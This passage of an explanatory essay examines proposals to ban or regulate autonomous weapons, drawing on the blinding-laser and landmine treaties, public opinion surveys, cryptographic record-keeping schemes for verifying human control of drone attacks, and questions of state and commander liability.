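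He gives the example of a simple four-legged robot that carries explosives to a set of coordinates. While it is walking, the military outpost there becomes a makeshift hospital. His principle would require someone to inspect the place just before the explosion. But a cruise missile can also hit a site that has changed since launch, so a ban this strict would cover weapons that armies have had for decades, and governments would refuse it.

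Wallach therefore accepts exceptions, including for systems that shoot down missiles, and would consider others for attacks on uncrewed submarines and for machines that protect refugees. Whoever wanted an exception would have to show that the weapon was controllable and accept responsibility for it. Putting the burden of proof on them is sensible, because at present critics have to prove that a weapon is dangerous. But this would work only if someone other than the army that wants the weapon judged the proof.

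### Blinding lasers

The closest precedent for banning a weapon before armies use it is a protocol to the CCW that states adopted in October 1995. It forbids laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently, as well as selling or giving them to anyone. The United States and China had both developed lasers that could damage eyes, but no army had used one widely. The ICRC and other campaigners argued that blinding soldiers for life was cruel, and governments agreed to the ban within a few years, even though the CCW works by consensus.

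The protocol restricts armies only slightly. They may still use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs and damage equipment, even if one of these lasers happens to blind somebody, and they have plenty of other ways to stop a soldier. Wallach adds that blinding lasers were relatively easy to define and that investigators can prove their use afterwards. A doctor can examine an injured eye, but nobody can tell from a bullet wound whether a person or a program aimed the gun.

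A ban on autonomous weapons as narrow as the laser protocol might well pass by consensus. A ban using China's definition of an unacceptable autonomous weapon would be a candidate, since no army wants a weapon that fits it.

### Landmines

An anti-personnel mine is already a crude autonomous weapon. Someone buries it, and it later kills whoever steps on it. The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty defines such a mine as one set off by "the presence, proximity or contact of a person". The ICRC uses the same three nouns in its proposal on autonomous weapons.

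The definition comes surprisingly close to the rule about kill decisions. A Claymore mine sprays steel balls in one direction. Under the treaty, a soldier may set it off by hand but may not leave it to a tripwire. The mine is the same in both cases, and the law depends on whether a person chose to fire it. Critics of a ban on autonomous weapons often object that autonomy is a feature and not a type of weapon, but here 162 countries have accepted a ban on a feature. (They had the advantage that an inspector can see a tripwire.)

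Supporters of the Ottawa Treaty, which bans anti-personnel mines, got it by negotiating outside the CCW, where consensus had produced only modest limits on mines. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) describes how Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, hosted a conference of 50 states in October 1996 and closed it by inviting governments to return in fourteen months to sign a finished ban. In December 1997, 122 governments signed. Members may never use, make, store or transfer the mines, and they cannot opt out of any part of the treaty. They must destroy their stocks within four years and clear their land within ten.

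The treaty has no permanent inspection body. Campaigners monitor compliance and shame violators, and for a long time this worked well. According to Global Rift, 94 countries have destroyed more than 55 million mines. The United States, Russia and China never joined, but for years even the main holdouts largely avoided using the mines.

After Russia invaded Ukraine, five countries on or near Russia's border left the treaty: Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that they cited the security of their region. The treaty allows this on six months' notice, but a country at war has to wait until the war ends. Ukraine therefore announced that it was suspending the treaty, which the terms do not allow. The campaigners' annual report found that Ukraine had used anti-personnel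 mines, although Russia had used them far more widely.

The same report counted 6,929 people killed or injured in 2025 by mines and other leftover explosives, the most in five years. About 84 per cent were civilians. Most of the increase was unrelated to the withdrawals. Myanmar, where both sides in a civil war lay mines, had 1,891 casualties, and Syria had 1,602 as people returned home after the fall of the Assad government.

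Countries that face no invasion have mostly stayed in the mine ban treaty, and Lebanon, Tonga and the Marshall Islands recently joined. But the countries that left are among those most likely to need mines, and autonomous drones are far more useful to them than mines. Most of them had been members for two decades.

### Would rivals defect?

A common objection to any ban is that only the worst governments would ignore it, leaving them with the best weapons. In the LessWrong discussion, one participant predicted that if killer robots were illegal, "only rogue nations will have massive drone armies". Another replied in *Near-Term Risk* that a minor power would gain little by breaking the ban, because if Iran built autonomous drones while the major powers kept to piloted ones, the American military would still have too many other advantages. This participant thought the greater danger was that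 one major power would start building autonomous drones and the rest would follow.

That reply assumes the major powers would comply. Satellites might reveal a large drone fleet, but a third participant pointed out that a government could openly build ordinary piloted drones and change their software at the last minute. The answer was that changing the software on a slow surveillance drone would hardly be worth the diplomatic trouble, while a fighter aircraft that reacted faster than any pilot would be worth it but harder to disguise. This was reasonable in 2013, but it is less convincing now that small drones lose their radio links near the target, because a software change could determine whether thousands of them hit anything.

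*Just War and Robots' Killings* (Simpson and Müller, 2016) used landmines to answer the claim that others will build autonomous weapons anyway. States had agreed to give up one useful weapon, so it was not naive to think they might give up another. The paper added that people find it easier to forgo a gain they do not yet have than to give up one they rely on, so the decision should be made before armies had the technology.

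Events have since weakened the case for a ban on both points. Ukraine already relies on terminal guidance, and the members that felt most threatened have left the landmine treaty. The philosophers think that some autonomous weapons could be permissible, so they were not campaigning for a total ban anyway.

Kyle Bogosian, a former member of a field artillery unit, argues in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that arms control works only for weapons that are not vital to national security. He thinks activism will not stop rivals from building autonomous weapons if they feel compelled to. Chemical and biological weapons mostly fit his claim. Landmines fit it too, now that the frontline states have decided they need them.

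The objection is strongest against a total ban. Under the ICRC's proposal, a country facing a rival that cheated could still use piloted drones against soldiers, autonomous weapons against tanks and radars, and automatic guns against the rival's drones. The chemical treaty similarly lets its members research gas masks and antidotes. A government that obeyed the rules would still be at some disadvantage, but not helpless.

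### Lives that a ban might cost

Arkin argues that autonomous weapons could eventually kill fewer civilians than soldiers do. If he is right, a permanent ban would lead to more civilian deaths. But a ban only on weapons aimed at people would still allow software that stops a human from firing on a hospital. Wallach would let states add exceptions as the technology improved, but this would make the ban depend on how accurate the weapons are and abandon the claim that a machine should never decide to kill.

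Simpson and Müller would regulate the weapons much as governments regulate drugs. They give the example of an anti-malaria pill that makes a few patients hallucinate. A regulator has to decide what rate is acceptable, perhaps one patient in a thousand, and test the pill on enough people to see whether it stays within that limit. Similarly, an authority could set the rate of wrongful attacks that a type of weapon must not exceed, provided the weapon shared out the risks of war fairly. Simpson and Müller also reject Sparrow's responsibility gap. They think whoever deploys an unreliable robot is responsible for its attacks, just as a warlord who arms children is responsible for whom they shoot.

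This is a clearer standard than the American directive's "acceptable levels" of failure, but the comparison with medicine has limits. Patients can report side effects and sue, whereas the people a weapon kills by mistake are often behind enemy lines. The regulator also works for the government that fired the weapon. Wallach adds that every software update can change how a weapon behaves, so testing would never end.

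Autonomous weapons could replace soldiers in dangerous places. Wallach calls this their most obvious moral good, but fears it would also make governments more willing to start wars. Bogosian finds that argument distasteful because it keeps soldiers like him at risk to restrain politicians, and would equally justify banning medics and body armour. He also notes that remotely piloted machines protect soldiers just as well, so banning only autonomous ones would not remove the temptation to start wars.

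Suppose that half the people who die in wars are civilians, a figure Bogosian uses, and that machines replaced every soldier on both sides without changing how many civilians died in each war. Total deaths would then rise only if the number of wars more than doubled. If only one side had the machines, and the two armies would otherwise have lost equal numbers, total deaths would rise if the number of wars increased by more than a third. Nobody knows how much more often governments would fight, and Bogosian thought it could go either way.

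### Can campaigners use the same strategy again?

Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer, two political scientists, argued in *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (2021) that the campaign against autonomous weapons had borrowed too much from earlier campaigns, including those against landmines and blinding lasers. Each of those campaigns named a particular weapon and showed how it harmed people, but autonomy is a function that engineers can add to many weapons, so there is no single object to ban.

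Rosert and Sauer also thought campaigners relied too heavily on the claim that autonomous weapons cannot tell civilians from soldiers. Landmines never could, but better software could allow drones to do so. They would put more weight on human dignity and ask governments to accept a duty to keep humans in control of the use of force, rather than a ban on a category of weapon.

The advice about accuracy is sound, and Gubrud had said much the same. A duty of human control also has a problem, because governments can sign it and still disagree about what control means. Türkiye and Austria disagreed about this in Geneva. Under a ban on machines that target people, an officer would at least know what not to launch.

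Another difference is that autonomous weapons don't cause distinctive injuries. Landmine campaigners could introduce diplomats to people who had lost their legs. The attack on Zaporizhzhia killed three people, but their injuries look like those from any other drone attack. Any stigma would therefore have to come more from the idea of a machine choosing whom to kill than from the sight of the injuries.

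### How strong is the public's revulsion?

Polls that the research company Ipsos ran in more than 20 countries for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots found that about six in ten people opposed autonomous weapons. That is a clear majority, like the 56 per cent in Arkin's survey, but it is far from unanimous.

Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) tested the feeling in more detail in *Beyond Killer Robots*. Ipsos surveyed 1,000 adults online for them in each of nine countries between January and March 2026, with quotas for age, gender and region. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). These ranged from finding supply routes in satellite images to a defence system that "automatically detects and destroys enemy units" with no human intervention. They also said how far they agreed, again from 1 to 7, that machines should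 never make decisions about life and death without human control.

The table gives average scores. The middle of the scale is 4.

| Country | Machines should never decide on life and death without human control | AI may identify targets for air strikes | AI may destroy enemy units without human intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 6.17 | 4.92 | 4.15 |
| Italy | 6.14 | 5.04 | 4.65 |
| United Kingdom | 6.13 | 4.67 | 3.89 |
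| Finland | 6.12 | 4.93 | 4.22 |
| France | 6.12 | 5.03 | 4.42 |
| Spain | 6.09 | 5.22 | 4.87 |
| United States | 6.05 | 4.85 | 4.31 |
| Taiwan | 5.71 | 5.38 | 5.06 |
| China | 5.49 | 5.41 | 4.98 |

People in all nine countries agreed with the rule, strongly in most of them. Yet in every country except Britain, the average respondent slightly supported an autonomous system that seems to break it. That system was still the least popular of the six uses in every country. Respondents found software that recommends targets, as Lavender did, clearly acceptable.

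Perhaps respondents thought that whoever switched the system on was in control. The wording also made the weapon sound more acceptable by describing a *defence* system that attacks *enemy units*. Jungherr and colleagues expect that an offensive weapon would have met more resistance. The scores in the first column may be a little too high, because people tend to agree with high-minded statements when an interviewer presents them.

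The average ratings for the weapons may also be too high, because many people said they could not judge, and those more opposed to autonomous weapons in principle were more likely to leave all six uses unrated. In France, 904 people responded to the statement about life and death, but only 674 rated the autonomous system.

Opposition in principle to autonomous weapons was also a weak predictor of how respondents rated the autonomous system. Jungherr and colleagues compared respondents who were alike in other respects. Those who were one standard deviation (a typical amount) more opposed rated the system only 0.17 points lower. Those who were one standard deviation more convinced of AI's benefits to society rated it 0.74 points higher, a difference about four times as large.

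The survey did not cover Ukraine, Russia, Israel, Turkey or South Korea, where people have more reason to think about autonomous weapons. It also did not ask whether respondents would change their minds if an enemy had such weapons. Horowitz asked Americans a similar question in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016). Their support for developing autonomous weapons rose when he told them that other countries or armed groups were doing so, and they were much more willing to use the weapons to protect American troops.

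Fear of a rival can evidently outweigh even an established stigma. Finland left the landmine treaty less than three weeks before the 2026 survey began, and Finns supported the rule about as strongly as anyone surveyed.

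## Checking compliance when the forbidden feature is software

Fear of a rival would do less damage to a treaty if governments could check what the rival was doing. This is unusually hard with autonomous weapons. Chemical weapons inspectors can look for the chemicals, but a drone that waits for its pilot to choose a target can be physically identical to one that chooses for itself, and an update or a changed setting can turn one into the other.

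Some aircraft makers now advertise how easily their aircraft's software can be swapped. *Northrop Grumman completes eighth mission autonomy test flight, proving mid-flight software swap* (McDonald, 2026) reports that on 15 April 2026 a test aircraft over California switched between three companies' autonomy software without landing. A month earlier, Shield AI (2026) announced that its program had flown the aircraft through "target engagement maneuvers". Buyers like swappable software because it frees them from depending on one supplier. But an inspector who examined such an aircraft on the runway would learn little about which program would be flying it an hour later.

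Inspectors could ask to read a weapon's code, but in *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024), Jürgen Altmann, one of ICRAC's founders, expects armed forces to refuse. Even if they agreed, they could load a different version as soon as the inspectors left. Altmann quotes a US commission on AI and national security, which called arms control of such weapons "currently technically unverifiable".

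A ban on all uncrewed armed vehicles would be much easier to check, since inspectors can see a gun or a bomb bay. Altmann would prefer such a ban on security grounds but thinks it is too late, because around 40 countries already own armed drones.

### A sealed record of every attack

*Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) proposed that inspectors check after an attack whether a human had ordered it, rather than try to prove that a drone cannot attack by itself.

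The scheme relies on a cryptographic hash, a calculation that turns any file into a short string of characters. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021) gives the example of the Book of Genesis, which a common hash function reduces from 39,808 words to 64 characters. The same text always gives the same string, a small change gives a completely different one, and nobody can work back from the string to the text. An army can therefore hand over the hash of a video without revealing the video, and if it later alters the video, the hash will no longer match.

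Suppose that a remotely piloted drone fires a missile at a truck. With invented times, the scheme would work like this:

1. **Keys.** The operator and the commander each have a physical key that carries a code for their identity. The weapon does not work without the keys.
2. **Selection, 14:02:10.** The operator marks the truck on the screen. The console saves what the screen displays, the operator's commands and a video of the operator's hands on the controls.
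3. **Command, 14:02:31.** The operator presses the button to fire. A "glass box" on the console, so called because anyone may know how its hardware and software work, stores a hash of the recording and the time of the command. The army keeps the recording itself.
4. **Launch, 14:02:32.** Another glass box, on the drone, detects the launch and stores the time and a hash of the drone's own data. The console also sends its hash and time stamp to the drone, which shows that the two were in contact.
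5. **Deposit.** Inspectors from an organisation set up under the treaty visit periodically and copy the hashes.
6. **Challenge.** Four months later, another government alleges that the drone attacked a truck full of farmers by itself. The organisation asks the army for the recording, hashes it and compares the result with the string it already holds.

Altmann thinks the wait before opening a record could be months, though probably not much more than a year, so that the recording no longer helps the enemy. The organisation could also open some records at random.

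| What the inspectors find | What they can conclude |
|---|---|
| The hashes match, and the command came before the launch | Nobody changed the recording after the box sealed it, and the console issued a command before the drone fired |
| The hashes do not match | The army has handed over an altered recording or the wrong one |
| The launch came before the command | The drone did not wait for the operator |
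| The drone recorded a launch but received nothing from a console | The link failed, or nobody gave a command |
| Neither box has an entry | There is no record to open |

### What a matching record leaves open

A hash shows only that a recording has not changed since the box sealed it. If an army feeds the box a staged video, the hash will still match. Gubrud and Altmann concede that it is hard to prove that a particular person gave a command. The keys and the camera make forgery harder, but inspectors would still need to compare the recording with something the army did not supply, such as wreckage or a villager's phone video.

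A recording also cannot show that the operator thought about the attack. In the example, inspectors would see that 21 seconds passed between the selection and the command, and what was on the screen during that time. If the Israeli army had kept such records, they would have shown how long officers spent on each of Lavender's targets, but not whether approval was more than a formality. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) discusses a similar difficulty with the European Union's AI Act. Auditors can check a system's documentation much as they would for any other software, but it is harder to test whether human oversight works.

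The 2013 proposal sets a standard for the people in the recording. The commander must be able to tell fighters from civilians "without relying on machine assessment, target recognition or preprocessing of raw data", and must otherwise hold fire. An operator who cannot reliably control the attack with the controls provided must refuse to use the weapon. The first requirement would rule out approving a name because software gave it a high score. Taken literally, it would also rule out a thermal camera, which must process raw data to produce a picture, so negotiators would have to loosen it.

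The most serious gap is that an army might not record every attack. Opening records at random works well against false entries. If an army had logged 10,000 attacks and faked 2 per cent of the records, inspectors who opened 150 would have about a 95 per cent chance of opening at least one fake, though they would still have to recognise it. But if the army used unregistered drones without a glass box for its autonomous attacks, inspectors could open all 10,000 records and find nothing wrong.

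Gubrud and Altmann would require governments to register every remotely operated weapon. Inspectors could then compare the number of drones an army had received with the number in its stores and the number of attacks it had recorded. In a war like the one in Ukraine, the comparison would not prove much, because an army can plausibly say that jamming brought down the missing drones.

Drones that explode on impact destroy the glass box too. For these, Altmann suggests sending the drone's data to the control station just before the attack and computing both hashes there. That works for a Ukrainian drone whose pilot locks on before the link fails, but the record ends at that point. If the software then switches to a different truck, the record will still show a human choosing the first one. A drone normally hits within seconds of lock-on, so an explosion six minutes later may be a sign that the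 target changed.

Altmann thinks the scheme would add little to the cost of the weapons, because armies already routinely record remotely controlled attacks. He also says researchers have yet to build and test the system or study systematically how someone might cheat. Work on related devices is at an early stage. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classifies proposals to verify how a company trained an AI model, including firmware that hashes copies of the model during training, as still needing research and development.

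### Evidence that an army does not hand over

*Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (Kallenborn, 2025) looks for evidence that does not depend on the army's cooperation. If a drone reacts faster than any human could, or hundreds of drones adapt to events together, people are probably not controlling each drone. Neither sign is conclusive, since an army can also send hundreds of drones along routes programmed beforehand. Altmann adds that if a swarm splits into many independent groups, inspectors can ask whether the army had enough operators to control them all.

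Wreckage is better evidence. Kallenborn considers it strong evidence of autonomy if a drone has no means of receiving commands, and the Ukrainian investigators relied on this when they found no antennas on the drones over Zaporizhzhia. A specialised AI chip is much weaker evidence, because a drone with a human operator may also use one for terminal guidance. Military drones may encrypt their data or destroy themselves, and an army that knows about the antenna test could fit its autonomous drones with dummy antennas.

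These methods are most useful for unrecorded attacks, because investigators can examine a wreck whether or not anyone registered the drone. But they work only after someone has used the weapon and if investigators can reach the wreck.

### Other ways to stop or catch cheating

**Weapons reviews** are meant to stop an army from adopting a weapon or an update without asking whether it is lawful. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to determine whether a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol but runs its own reviews, as *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) notes.

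Reviewers used to examine weapons whose software stayed the same after delivery. The Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design II* (2026) explains that they now have to keep up with frequent updates sent by radio, and that much of the software is a trade secret. Testing it properly is also expensive. Boulanin, in *Implementing Article 36 Weapon Reviews in the Light of Increasing Autonomy*, thinks the cost gives states a good reason to share information. The simulated missions that Arkin and colleagues are developing might make some tests cheaper, but a score would apply only to the software version tested.

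Mittelsteadt suggests hashing the approved code so that inspectors can later check whether the weapon is still running it. This would catch an unauthorised update, but it would miss a switch from piloted to autonomous mode if the approved program already contained both, unless the hash also covered the settings. A state's review of its own weapons cannot expose a government that intends to cheat either.

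**Physical design limits** address the risk that a software update could switch autonomy on. Mittelsteadt would divide a drone's systems into open zones and secret ones that inspectors may not enter. Inspectors would assume the secret zones contained AI and check only that it could not operate the weapon. For example, the missile launcher might accept commands only from the pilot's radio receiver, with no wire from the navigation computer. A software update could not add that wire, so an army would have to rewire every drone, which takes longer and involves more people than sending out new software.

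This could work well for a large drone that carries missiles. It would work less well for the small exploding drones in Ukraine, which fly into their targets and so have no launcher to isolate. A designer could keep the explosive switched off until the pilot armed it, but the pilot could still arm it at take-off and let the drone find its own target.

Mittelsteadt also proposes checking drones for AI chips, though he admits that small drones may be able to run AI on ordinary processors. Another of his proposals is to fit drones with a sensor that learns the faint radio emissions of the approved software and raises an alarm if they change. In research for the Pentagon, a similar method detected malicious software more than 99 per cent of the time. But power lines and jamming equipment can disturb the emissions, so the sensor might raise false alarms whenever a drone got near the front.

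**Export controls** are meant to stop a government from buying weapons it has promised not to make, or selling them to someone who made no such promise. iPRAW's *LAWS and Export Control Regimes* (2020), by an international panel of scientists, examined four international export agreements, which mostly define restricted goods by physical features such as weight, range and speed. None dealt specifically with software for autonomous targeting, and much of the software that could help a drone recognise objects is free to download. A seller also cannot guarantee how much control the buyer's soldiers will exercise over the weapon. Export controls might keep complete weapons away from some buyers, but they are unlikely to stop a competent engineer from building one from a commercial drone.

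**Limits on numbers** reduce how much a government can gain by suddenly switching its armed drones to autonomous mode. A government with 500 drones gains much less than one with 500,000, even if nobody notices the software update. Cold War treaties limited tanks and missiles in this way, but those were large, expensive and fairly easy to count. Kallenborn reports that Russia and Ukraine have each built more than a million drones, many of them small enough to hide in a garage. Limits seem practical only for large aircraft, ships and ground vehicles.

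**Inspection of tests** is meant to detect secret preparation. Gubrud and Altmann argue that the most powerful autonomous weapons would need a lot of testing in autonomous mode, which a government would struggle to hide. *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* (Gubrud, 2014) therefore proposes routine visits to the places where companies and armies develop and test such weapons. The argument is good for fleets of uncrewed fighter aircraft but weaker for simple weapons, since, as Kallenborn points out, hobbyists have built autonomous paintball guns at home. Engineers can also do some of their testing in simulation, and Russia and Ukraine have tested autonomous drones in their war.

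Monitoring the large data centres that train advanced AI would not solve the problem of checking compliance. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that small-scale AI may often be enough for a narrow military purpose.

According to the same work, when several measures are combined, a government that wants to avoid getting caught will choose the way of cheating least likely to be noticed. If inspectors would catch a forged record 90 per cent of the time, an illegal update 60 per cent of the time and an unregistered drone 5 per cent of the time, that government faces a 5 per cent risk. Better glass boxes would not change that, so the treaty organisation would do more good by spending its money on finding unregistered drones.

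Perfect detection may not be necessary, however. Mittelsteadt quotes Paul Nitze, an American arms negotiator, who thought verification was good enough if it revealed a militarily significant violation in time to respond. By that standard, verification could miss a few hidden drones as long as it exposed a hidden fleet. This would address a government's worry about losing a war, but the undetected drones could still kill people.

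Governments would also have to let the inspectors in. Uppsala University (2026) argues that verification needs trust between rivals at a time when both feel vulnerable, and that this condition has disappeared since the end of the Cold War. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor. If the two countries cannot agree to count missiles, they are unlikely to let foreign inspectors film their drone operators' hands. Altmann suggests that governments start before there is a treaty, by voluntarily depositing hashes with an intermediary that both sides trust. They would have a reason to take part, because they could then prove their innocence if falsely accused of an autonomous attack.

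### Making the state or the manufacturer pay

If inspectors did establish that a drone had killed the farmers without a human command, the state that launched it would be the easiest party to hold responsible. Under the 1977 protocol, a state is responsible for everything members of its armed forces do and owes compensation for violations, even if nobody has identified a guilty individual. The state could not excuse itself by saying that the software chose the target, because its soldiers launched the drone.

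Getting a state to pay compensation can take years, even when everyone knows who fired the missile. The United States settled Iran's claim over the airliner that the USS Vincennes shot down only in 1996, nearly eight years later. It agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families but did not admit legal liability.

Relatives of the dead had also sued the US government and the companies that built the ship's combat system. An American appeals court dismissed the case in 1992 because US law shields the government from claims over its forces' wartime combat activities, and the court extended that protection to the manufacturers. A company also has a defence in American courts if it followed a government-approved design and warned of the dangers it knew about.

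European law is moving towards stricter rules for software in general. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 EU directive that makes a product's ability to keep learning after it is sold one factor in whether courts judge it defective. This test would suit a weapon whose behaviour changes with every update, but people bombed in another country would first have to find a court willing to hear their case.

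Manufacturers therefore have little to fear from the victims. A treaty could change this by making it an offence for a company to supply an update that allows a registered drone to attack without a command. The company usually knows what its update does, but the officer who installs it may not.

### Can a court convict the commander?

A commander who deliberately sends an autonomous weapon to kill civilians commits a war crime, just as if he had used a rifle. The difficult case is when he did not want civilians to die but knew they might.

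Command responsibility, the doctrine lawyers often turn to, does not cover crimes without a human perpetrator. It makes a commander guilty if he knew or should have known that his troops were committing crimes and failed to stop them, but a drone cannot commit a crime. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems Under International Law*, Akkus (2020) considers proposals to extend the doctrine to machines or to split responsibility among several people, and finds them unworkable. He would instead require that a weapon be unable to select or attack a target without human input.

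A prosecutor could also charge the commander directly for the attack. The International Criminal Court normally requires proof that the accused meant to cause a result or knew that it would follow in the ordinary course of events. Its judges have read this knowledge requirement as near certainty, so recklessness (knowingly taking an unjustified risk) is generally not enough.

If each drone launch has a 2 per cent chance of killing civilians by mistake, the chance that at least one of 100 launches does so is about 87 per cent. But a prosecutor would usually have to prove what the commander knew about a particular attack, and no single launch is nearly certain to kill civilians. The commander could therefore expect two wrongful attacks and still have a good defence to each charge.

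People who think existing law is enough reply that other courts are stricter. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness when it convicted Stanislav Galić, who commanded the forces besieging Sarajevo, and many countries punish reckless killing under their criminal or military law. They add that a 2 per cent risk may be lawful if the target is important enough, as it can be with artillery. In his ICRAC essay, Gubrud asked whether a commander who understood a weapon's limits could accept responsibility for a calculated risk, as he does when he sends soldiers who may misjudge what they see.

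Critics reply that often nobody understands the limits well enough to calculate the risk. GIGA, a German research institute, goes too far in arguing that the law cannot assign responsibility for such a weapon's unlawful acts because no single person sufficiently understands or controls how it decides. The state remains responsible whatever its officers understood. But the argument fairly describes the difficulty in a criminal trial, where the commander can say that he relied on the tests, the testers that the software has changed since, and the programmers that they did not choose the target.

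Blycha and colleagues answer the claim that nobody could have foreseen what the machine would do. The civil law of negligence requires only that the kind of harm was foreseeable, not exactly how it came about. If everyone knows that AI systems sometimes act unpredictably, then unpredictability is part of the foreseeable risk and cannot be an excuse. They are writing about AI agents in general, and their argument would help a family suing for compensation more than a prosecutor who has to prove what the commander knew. But it suggests that, under a national law against reckless killing, an officer who launches a weapon because nobody can say what it will do might not avoid responsibility by remaining ignorant.

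Existing law can deal with more cases than its critics often suggest, but the ICC's rules probably leave a commander who was only reckless unpunished. Sparrow's doubt about punishing a person for a machine's choice is less of a problem when the commander is tried for his own decision to take the risk.

A treaty could avoid much of the argument by punishing the launch instead of the deaths. Drunk drivers commit an offence even if they hit nobody, and prosecutors need not prove that they foresaw an accident. A treaty could likewise make it a crime to launch a weapon without a working glass box, or to let it attack without a human command. Gubrud and Altmann propose that each country penalise breaches of the treaty in its own law, and the sealed records they propose would identify the operator and the commander responsible.

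Those countries would still have to prosecute their own officers, and a government that had ordered the cheating would not do that. The 2013 proposal therefore also gives soldiers and citizens a duty to refuse to take part and to report violations. People would have to write, test and install an illegal update for thousands of drones, and if a treaty protected them for speaking up, one of them might report the update before anyone used it.
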